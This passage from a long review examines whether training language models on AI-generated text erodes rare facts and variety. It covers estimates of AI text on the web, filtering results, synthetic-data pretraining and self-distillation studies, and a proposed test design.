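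Neither study tracked rare content separately. Pooling text from several models helps the tail only if they leave out different things. If four models each have a 37% chance of omitting a name, and the omissions are independent, all four omit it 2% of the time. Real models' omissions are much less independent, since many models train on Common Crawl and Wikipedia. If every developer also samples with top-p at 0.95, their models may all exclude the same unlikely word.

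### How much of the web do models write?

Developers also take in synthetic text without intending to, through web crawls. Three studies from 2026 estimated how much there is:

| Study | Pages examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 10,000 English pages from each of 49 crawls | 10% of pages in July 2026, and 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release |
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages in all languages, from 71 crawls | About 24% of pages in August 2026 |
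| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published websites in the Internet Archive | 35% |

The first comes from Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* They scored pages from Common Crawl with Open Pangram, a program that rates text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated). They counted any page that scored 0.2 or more, which could include pages that a person wrote and a chatbot heavily edited.

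The Pew Research Center methodology describes several weaknesses. The program flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT as AI-written, though almost none of them can have been. Its labels matched those of a more accurate commercial version on 96% of pages, but most of the matches were pages that both labeled human. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and these are not a random sample, so the 35% figure applies only to dated pages.

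Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for such errors in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They ran Open Pangram on every page and a second detector on English pages. They used crawls from before 2022 to estimate how often the detectors wrongly flag human text, and labelled examples to estimate how often they miss AI text. They then weighted the results to represent all eligible pages in Common Crawl. Their 95% interval for August 2026 is 22.9% to 24.4%. The interval doesn't cover every source of error, since the labelled examples may not resemble what people now publish.

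The gap between 10% and 24% is wide for studies that used the same archive and shared a detector. Language doesn't explain it, because Pew looked only at English pages, where Visokay and colleagues found more AI text than in other languages. The correction for missed pages and the exclusion of pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text are likelier reasons. Both studies count pages, so neither gives the share of words or tokens that are AI-generated.

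Visokay and colleagues found that the share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 and has risen by 8.1 points a year since. At that pace it would reach half of all pages in late 2029.

AI text is spread unevenly across the web. Pew found it on about 9% of .com pages in early 2026 but on about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites by how many important sites link to them. They found AI text on 11.6% of pages on the best-connected sites, such as the Internet Archive and Harvard, and on 27.5% of pages on the least-connected ones. The two least-connected groups, which include sites for a rabbit breeder and a pizza restaurant, accounted for 79% of the growth since 2021.

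Small sites like these hold many of the facts that appear nowhere else, so the growth is greatest in the tail of the web. But the owner of a dog-walking service has to give the chatbot the prices and opening hours, which makes this a form of seeded generation. It may preserve the facts while making the wording more uniform. Nobody appears to have measured whether the facts survive, but Pew's counts are consistent with the change in wording. Between early 2023 and early 2026, em dashes roughly doubled in frequency on recent pages, and phrases of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" rose from 0.87 to 2.36 per 10,000 words.

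Dilution makes a name less common by at most the AI-written share of the text. If AI-written pages made up 24% of a crawl and never mentioned the Quennells, the name would be 24% less common than on the human pages alone. If they made up half, it would be half as common. The loss would not compound as long as the human pages stayed online and the AI share stayed the same.

### Are recent crawls worse training data?

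The direct test would be to train identical models on equal amounts of text from an older and a newer crawl, then test both on rare facts that predate the older crawl. No such test seems to have been published. There is some evidence, though, on whether the standard filters keep out bad machine-made text.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) studied tools that website owners use against AI crawlers. One of them, Nepenthes, traps crawlers in a maze of nonsense pages, which a simple program generates by chaining words together. FineWeb is a widely used public training corpus filtered from Common Crawl. The researchers searched its documents from two crawls, more than 443 million in total, and found one maze page. FineWeb's language filter had rated that page as English with a confidence of 0.985. When the researchers reproduced the whole filtering process, it kept 3.0% of the archived maze pages.

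Code filters did much worse. The StarCoder2 training corpus's filters let through 93.6% of the code from another tool, Poison Fountain, even though 66.5% of the samples the researchers audited had defects. They concluded that filters for surface quality can't keep such material out, and that developers need to check whether content is correct or where it came from. Most AI text on the web is more fluent than a Nepenthes maze, so it probably passes web filters more easily.

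Watermarks may make recent model-generated text easier to recognise. TechSpot reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the first Claude models to watermark their text invisibly, by influencing the choice between several plausible words. The watermark is meant to survive copying and light editing. It can't identify text from earlier models that is already on the web, and other developers can use it only if they can detect it.

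### Do the collapse results apply to real training?

Schaeffer and colleagues give the most systematic answer. They describe five trends in how companies pretrain large models: more computing power, more data, better data, synthetic text that accumulates alongside real text, and a falling share of real text. They give more weight to studies that match these trends, and so forecast some tail loss but no catastrophe. The fifth trend is the worrying one, and they leave open whether the real share will fall towards zero.

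Branwen goes further and calls the collapse results inapplicable to all real training of language models, because nobody throws out all the real data and trains only on random model output. The essay then argues that old output can add information in its own right:

- An older model may have read books or websites that a newer one can't, so its output may preserve traces of deleted sources.
- People give models private documents, and parts of them reach the web through the answers.
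- A person who picks the best of 1,024 answers adds up to 10 bits of information, since log₂ 1,024 = 10.
- A long computation, such as a search through chess moves, can produce text that a new model learns from more cheaply than by repeating the search.

The first two would help the tail directly. Branwen's premise is correct for pretraining, so the theorem that everything eventually disappears doesn't apply there. But the premise doesn't address decoding bias or selection, which reduce rare content in the synthetic part of the data. The essay is also about whether old output is useful overall, and such output can be useful on average and still lack rare content.

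In the *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues concluded that developers must preserve access to the original human data and keep a supply of new data that no language model wrote. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the companies already hold the older data. Both can be right, because a corpus stored in 2021 preserves a village's medieval history but has nothing about a dialect word or local custom that appeared in 2025. For newer content, developers depend on a web with a growing share of AI text.

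Gal told Communications of the ACM that collapse is an important consideration but not the imminent disaster that some news coverage described. Collapse requires several steps, each depending on the output of the one before. Adding synthetic examples once, for instance to a small set of medical images, doesn't risk it. Gal advised companies not to train on synthetic data they had generated themselves, but OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra lists three earlier OpenAI models as sources. Whether that is risky depends on how much of the text began from human documents and how OpenAI checked it, and the summary covers neither.

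*Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) takes a more pessimistic view and focuses on language itself. It argues that collapse in language is likely to be subtle and hard to detect, and that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback may make rare forms rarer still. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University, a co-author of the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, said in the same magazine article that losing the tail could erase minority groups from a model's output, because they make up a small part of the data by definition. Koyejo added that researchers have not studied this well. Diyi Yang, also at Stanford, said one reason is that companies seldom make public the training process or intermediate versions of their largest models.

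## What do models trained on large amounts of generated text show?

Models trained mostly on generated text tend to do well on reasoning tests and badly on factual recall. The recall gap shrinks when the generator works from documents that contain the facts, or when ordinary web text stays in the training mix. Nearly all of this evidence comes from a single round of training, so it doesn't show whether the loss compounds over repeated rounds.

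### Rewritten web pages and invented textbooks

The most systematic comparison is *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. A team mostly from Meta trained over 1,000 models, with 100 million to 3 billion weights, on up to 200 billion tokens each. The team mixed pages from Common Crawl with text that another model had generated from such pages in three styles:

- **Articles.** The model rewrote a page as a clear, complete article in the style of Wikipedia.
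- **Questions and answers.** The model turned the page into a list of questions with answers.
- **Textbooks.** The model drafted a ten-chapter outline from the page, then wrote each chapter from the outline alone.

The team measured average loss on 15 collections of real text. Models trained only on articles or only on questions and answers did no better than models trained on web pages. But models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds web pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster at the larger data budgets. Training on textbooks alone gave a notably higher loss. Models trained on one third textbooks overtook those trained only on web text after about 20 billion tokens, while models trained on two thirds textbooks stayed behind.

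In a finer search with about 400 more models, the best share of articles was around 30%. For textbooks, the best share was often under 5% in small runs and rose with scale. The benefits of generated text looked smaller for larger models than for larger datasets, which matters because the largest model in the study had only 3 billion weights.

The ranking of the styles is consistent with where the model got its facts. A model rewriting a page has the source text in its input, but a model writing a textbook chapter has only an outline and must fill in the rest from memory. Even rewriting can garble a rare fact. One source page advertised a cooling part with twice the cooling area of the stock unit, for 1978–1989 Porsche 911s. The article version kept the figures. In the question-and-answer version, a question about the cooling area of the stock unit had the answer "100% more cooling area than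 the stock unit". The model also misread the phrase "bolts in stock location" as a statement about where to put the bolts.

### What the word counts showed

The Meta team suspected that generated text would have a narrower vocabulary, so it counted how often each token occurred in the training sets and the test texts. Web pages covered the widest range of tokens, and their token frequencies were the closest to those of the test texts by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. Generated text covered a slightly narrower range, but models trained on mixtures of the two had a lower loss than models trained on web pages alone.

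Tokens that were common in the test texts but rare in a training set caused especially high losses. Examples were the Danish word "hvor", the Turkish "dön", and a full stop followed by a blank line, which the web pages seldom contained. No single training set covered everything, which helps explain why mixtures did well.

The result shows vocabulary shrinking while average loss improves. But the analysis counted single tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000, and a surname like Quennell breaks into pieces that also occur in other words. If the name disappeared from the training data, the counts would barely change. The method can therefore detect the loss of a language or symbol, but not the loss of a fact.

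The team describes its evidence on model collapse as mixed. Rewritten text caused no degradation at any scale the team tested or projected, but textbooks raised the loss in the way that earlier theoretical papers had predicted. However, the mixture with one third textbooks eventually beat web pages. The team also stresses that it studied a single round, so no model in the study trained on the output of a model that had itself trained on generated text.

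### Phi-4 and the cost of leaving out the web

Microsoft's Phi models rely heavily on generated text, and Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, tested what happens without any web pages. They trained a model with 13 billion weights on synthetic data alone, repeating each source more than 20 times. In a second version, direct rewrites of web pages made up half of the data. They compared both with phi-3-medium, an earlier model trained on web and synthetic text together:

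| Training data | General knowledge (TriviaQA) | Mathematics (MATH) | Coding (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | −14.8 points | +4.9 | +12.1 |
| Half synthetic, half web rewrites | −7.7 points | +8.1 | +13.3 |

TriviaQA is a set of general-knowledge questions that the model has to answer from memory. Abdin and colleagues report that models trained only on synthetic data also made up more false statements.

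They then varied the mixture in shorter runs of a trillion tokens. Compared with the mixture they finally chose, filling most of the budget with synthetic data lowered the TriviaQA score by 3.0 points, while combining synthetic data with filtered web pages raised it by 6.9 points. TriviaQA was the only benchmark that clearly benefited from web pages. The final model's training tokens were 40% synthetic data, 15% web rewrites and 15% web pages, with the rest from code, books and academic papers.

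The team may have selected against obscure facts when it built its synthetic data. It chose source passages for their reasoning and educational value. It also filtered collected questions by having a model answer each one several times, then discarding questions whose answers all agreed or were entirely inconsistent. A question about an obscure village would probably get a different guess each time, so the filter would drop it as too hard.

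The TriviaQA gap is large, but it does not measure tail loss, because the researchers did not separate common facts from rare ones. The finished Phi-4 also scored 3.0% on SimpleQA, a test of difficult short factual questions, compared with 7.6% for phi-3. That comparison is harder to interpret, because Phi-4's later training included examples meant to reduce false statements, and a model that declines to answer more often also makes fewer lucky guesses.

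Generated text can also improve recall. Abdin and colleagues argue that models have trouble producing a fact in a chat if it appears only in web forums, because the two styles differ, and that rewriting the fact in a chat style makes it easier to recall. *It's All Training* cites a stronger result by Lin and colleagues, who trained Llama 3.1 8B further on a trillion tokens of study material generated from Wikipedia. The resulting model was better than much larger models at answering factual questions from memory.

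### SYNTH models know their seed articles

The SYNTH corpus allows a more precise test because Pleias, which made it, knows which Wikipedia articles went into it. Pleias trained Baguettotron-600M, a model with about 600 million weights, on 158 billion tokens of SYNTH, and compared it with Qwen3-0.6B, a similar-sized model trained on roughly 36 trillion tokens. Baguettotron-600M scored 4.7 points lower on 22 multiple-choice tests, but only 0.7 points lower on eight open-ended ones. It lagged much further on tests where broad web knowledge helps, such as ARC-Challenge and GeoBench. Pleias attributes this to the limited set of seed articles.

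On direct tests of recall, Baguettotron-600M answered 24.0% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, 17.7% on Natural Questions, 10.0% on PopQA (which includes many little-known subjects) and 1.9% on SimpleQA. A model this small can't store much, so the low scores alone don't show that training on generated text caused them.

The team's test of articles outside the corpus is more informative. The team picked 500 subjects from the seed articles and 600 from other good Wikipedia articles, matched by page views. It asked each model what it knew about each subject, split the answers into separate claims and had another model check them against Wikipedia. The table gives the results for Pleias's largest model and for OLMoE, a web-trained model that uses about as many weights for each token. Accuracy is the number of claims Wikipedia supported divided by the number it either supported or contradicted,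 counting only answers where the model attempted the question.

| Model | Subjects in SYNTH: declined | Accuracy | Subjects outside SYNTH: declined | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron-MoE | 20% | 82% | 67% | 62% |
| OLMoE | 1% | 83% | 7% | 81% |

Both groups of subjects were about equally popular, so rarity doesn't explain the drop. The SYNTH model lacked knowledge of the other subjects because their articles weren't in the seed set. OLMoE had also trained on about 100 times as many tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using web text. The SYNTH model tended to decline partly because a fifth of its training questions called for a refusal, a correction or a hedge.

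Seeding can also add specialist knowledge. The team fine-tuned the 600-million-weight model on about 460 million tokens it had generated from telecommunications articles and technical standards. The model's accuracy on a telecommunications test rose from 41.6% to 56.7%, and the share of its claims about the standards that proved correct rose from 21.5% to 38.8%. Most web users will never read those standards, so they are a fair example of specialist tail content.

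### Text in one style stops helping

Variety in the generated text matters more as training runs get longer. *BeyondWeb* (2025), by DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, compared several ways of generating text from web pages. In its main experiments, generated text made up 40% of the training tokens. For a model with 1 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens, the average score across 14 benchmarks was:

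| Generated text mixed with web pages | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.7% |
| Textbook and blog style (Cosmopedia) | 52.2% |
| Question-and-answer rewrites | 52.5% |
| Several question styles (Nemotron-Synth) | 54.3% |
| Many formats and styles (BeyondWeb) | 57.4% |

The single-style datasets helped early, but the benefit levelled off, and in the longest runs the models trained on them began to overfit. The BeyondWeb models kept improving relative to the web-only model. The company behind BeyondWeb has a commercial interest in this result, but the Pleias team ran into a similar problem when one large model wrote the team's questions in a narrow range of phrasings.

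*BeyondWeb* also tested text that a model generated by simply continuing existing text, which is closer to the recursive experiments. A model trained on 10 billion tokens of web text, seen twice, scored 45.5%. Replacing the second pass with 10 billion tokens of continuations by Llama-3.1-8B raised the score to 46.2%, the same as training on 20 billion tokens of real text. One round of continuation therefore did not lower the average score, though Llama had been trained on far more than 20 billion tokens and may have added knowledge from that training. With the BeyondWeb rewrites, the score was 50.4%.

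On all 14 benchmarks, the model chooses from a fixed set of answers, so none of them tests whether it can produce an obscure fact from memory. The study shows that varying the format keeps training productive, but it doesn't show whether rare facts survive the rewriting.

### Fine-tuning a capable model on its own answers

Several groups in 2026 fine-tuned capable models on their own output, a method called self-distillation. This is close to one generation of a replacement loop, except that the questions come from outside the model.

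In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had each of six models write one solution per problem for about 10,000 programming problems. They removed empty answers and one-line stubs but didn't check whether the code worked. After fine-tuning on these solutions, Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved 55.3% of problems on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, in a single attempt, up from 42.4%. The share it solved at least once in five attempts rose from 53.5% to 71.6%. All six models improved in single attempts.

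The score over five attempts rose more than the score on one attempt, widening the gap between them from 11 points to 16. This suggests that the model had not settled on one answer per problem, because five identical attempts would score the same as one.

Zhang and colleagues explain the gain by distinguishing positions in a program where only one token works from positions, such as the start of a function, where several continuations would lead to valid solutions. Sampling with top-k or top-p removes the unlikely tokens at both kinds of position. Training on the samples therefore makes the model less likely to err where only one token works, while a high sampling temperature preserves the good alternatives elsewhere. The correctness of the training text mattered little. When the researchers sampled at a temperature of 2.0 without removing unlikely tokens, about 62% of the outputs contained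 no usable code, but the model fine-tuned on them still solved 48.1% of the problems.

In this case, losing part of the tail helped, because unlikely tokens in code are mostly errors. But trimming the tail also removes rare correct tokens, such as Quennell in a list of surnames. The researchers report that performance on mathematics and other coding tasks stayed broadly stable for their 30-billion-parameter models, but those tests would not detect the loss of rare surnames.

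Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, got the opposite result with unfiltered samples. Training Qwen3-4B on its own raw solutions made it worse on two sets of LiveCodeBench problems. They then had the model check its own answers by guessing the question from the answer, checking the facts and logic, and judging correctness. It repeated each check up to five times and kept only answers that passed every time. Training on the filtered answers improved the model from 45.1% to 49.0% on one set and from 37.5% to 41.9% on the other, and from 59.3% to 69.3% on a mathematics competition.

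The two groups used different model versions, problems and sampling settings, so it is hard to say why unfiltered samples helped in one case and hurt in the other. Temperature may be part of the reason. When Zhang and colleagues sampled without trimming, results were best when the sampling temperatures in training and testing multiplied to about 1.2. Lee and Liang generated their training data at a temperature of 0.8, which sharpens the model's distribution.

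Lee and Liang also found that a very strict filter can leave too little data when the model writes only a few answers per question. They warn that the method can reinforce a model's systematic mistakes and make it more confident in flawed reasoning.

A model trained repeatedly on its own output can keep improving for several rounds if a strict external check filters that output. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026), a model was repeatedly trained on its own programs that had passed a strict execution test, and each round's gain added to the last. The final model beat the original on all 25 held-out tasks. Eight samples with the strict test did better than 32 with a looser one.

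All three studies measured problem solving. They show that training a model on its own output need not make it worse overall, but they didn't test whether the models lost obscure facts or dialects.

### Similar answers from different models

Users notice a lack of variety between answers more often than a missing fact. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The answers formed two main clusters, a large one describing time as a river and a smaller one describing it as a weaver. Models from different companies may converge because their web data overlap, because the companies use similar methods after pretraining, or because one model's output ended up in another's training data, but similar answers alone aren't enough to identify the cause.

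Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in an October 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that this sameness is why training a model on too much of its own output makes it worse. He described model samples as silently collapsed, because each one looks reasonable but together they cover very little of what a person might write. His examples were that ChatGPT seems to tell only about three jokes, and that a model asked ten times for its thoughts on a book chapter gives much the same response each time.

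The evidence supports Karpathy's description of the samples. Ten near-copies of one answer give the next model little more information than a single copy. Whether his prediction about training holds depends on the setting. The self-distillation studies found gains with one sample per problem or with a good filter, and SYNTH's random settings avoided much of the sameness. His argument fits best where a model repeatedly writes open-ended text from similar prompts.

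### Where variety falls during training

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed three lines of models through the stages after pretraining. It measured variety in several ways, including the differences between the embeddings of answers to the same prompt. The loss came at different stages in each line:

- The Think line lost most of its variety in supervised fine-tuning.
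- The Instruct line lost most of its variety in direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.
- The RL-Zero line skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning. It kept a median of 94% of the pretrained model's variety across tasks, and at least 71% on every task.

Reinforcement learning increased variety on most tasks in the Think line, but in the Instruct line it removed 37% of the original variety on a set of school mathematics problems. On those problems, the reward for correct answers concentrated probability on the most common correct method.

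On story prompts, embeddings showed the models' answers converging on similar themes, but the stories still made logically distinct claims. Measuring theme alone would therefore overstate the loss of variety.

### Narrowing once or narrowing in a loop

Recursive training can't explain the drop in variety within these model lines, because the drop happens between one model's pretraining and its release. The pretrained version may still contain the rare content, which a developer could check by sampling a thousand surnames from it. If Quennell appears as often as in human text, the drop happened in post-training. If the name is missing there too, the cause is the pretraining data or how well the model learned from it.

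The two effects meet when text from a post-trained model enters the next model's pretraining data. Suppose the post-trained model mentions Quennell at 90%, or at only 10%, of the rate in its own pretrained version. Suppose also that human text always mentions the name at the true rate, and that each refit is exact. The table gives the name's frequency in the next pretrained model, and where that frequency settles if the loop continues:

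| Model-written share of pretraining text | Rate that post-training keeps | After one generation | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 90% | 98% of the true rate | 97% |
| 24% | 10% | 78% | 78% |
| 90% | 90% | 91% | 53% |
| 90% | 10% | 19% | 11% |

The lower share matches the estimate by Visokay and colleagues for web pages. At that share, repeated rounds of training on model output add almost nothing to the damage from the first round, even when post-training narrows the output severely. Repetition matters most when model text dominates the data and the narrowing is mild, because a small loss can then recur over many rounds. A single-round study is most likely to miss this case.

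### How to measure tail loss

A proper test would run several generations, giving every model the same human corpus and changing only the generated text. A control model would repeat the human text to match the token count, as in the *BeyondWeb* experiment, so that the effects of longer training would not be mistaken for effects of generated text. Each request would need its own random seed, and the researchers would test the pretrained model separately from the post-trained one. They would then need three measurements.

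To measure loss by frequency band, researchers would count how often names, words and phrases occur in the human corpus, group them into bands (1 to 10 occurrences, 10 to 100, and so on), and compute the loss on real text for each band. The pattern would help identify the cause. After five generations of a replacement loop, sampling drift alone would remove about 73% of the items that occurred once, but only about 4% of those that occurred ten times and almost none of those that occurred 100 times. If generating more text in each round did not reduce the losses in the rare bands, a decoding rule, a filter or a training error would be more likely than sampling drift to be the cause.

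**Recall of rare facts.** The test needs many questions about facts in each band, with answers that the model must produce itself. If recall in one band fell from 30% to 25%, a test with 100 questions in that band would probably miss it, because chance alone typically shifts the difference between two models by about 6 points. With 2,000 questions per band, that shift is about 1.4 points. The Pleias team's method of matching subjects by page views would help to separate rare facts from facts that the developer left out.

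To test coverage, researchers would draw a large sample of text from each model and count how many items in each band appear. They should compare that count with the count from an equally large sample of human text, rather than with the full list, because even a perfect sample misses some rare items by chance. A model that answers questions about the Quennells correctly but never mentions them unprompted would pass the recall test but fail this one, and its output would make poor training data for the next model.

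Two groups have each carried out part of this design. Guo, Wu and Yiu ran several generations and reported results for rare items separately, and the Meta team examined loss token by token at a much larger scale, but neither group did both.

The compute needed does not seem prohibitive. Training Baguettotron-600M took 843 GPU-hours, so training five generations under four conditions would take about 17,000. Generating the text could take more than training, since producing the final SYNTH corpus took about 6,100 GPU-hours, but SYNTH used much larger models to write it. The Meta team used over 100,000 GPU-hours for its single-round study.
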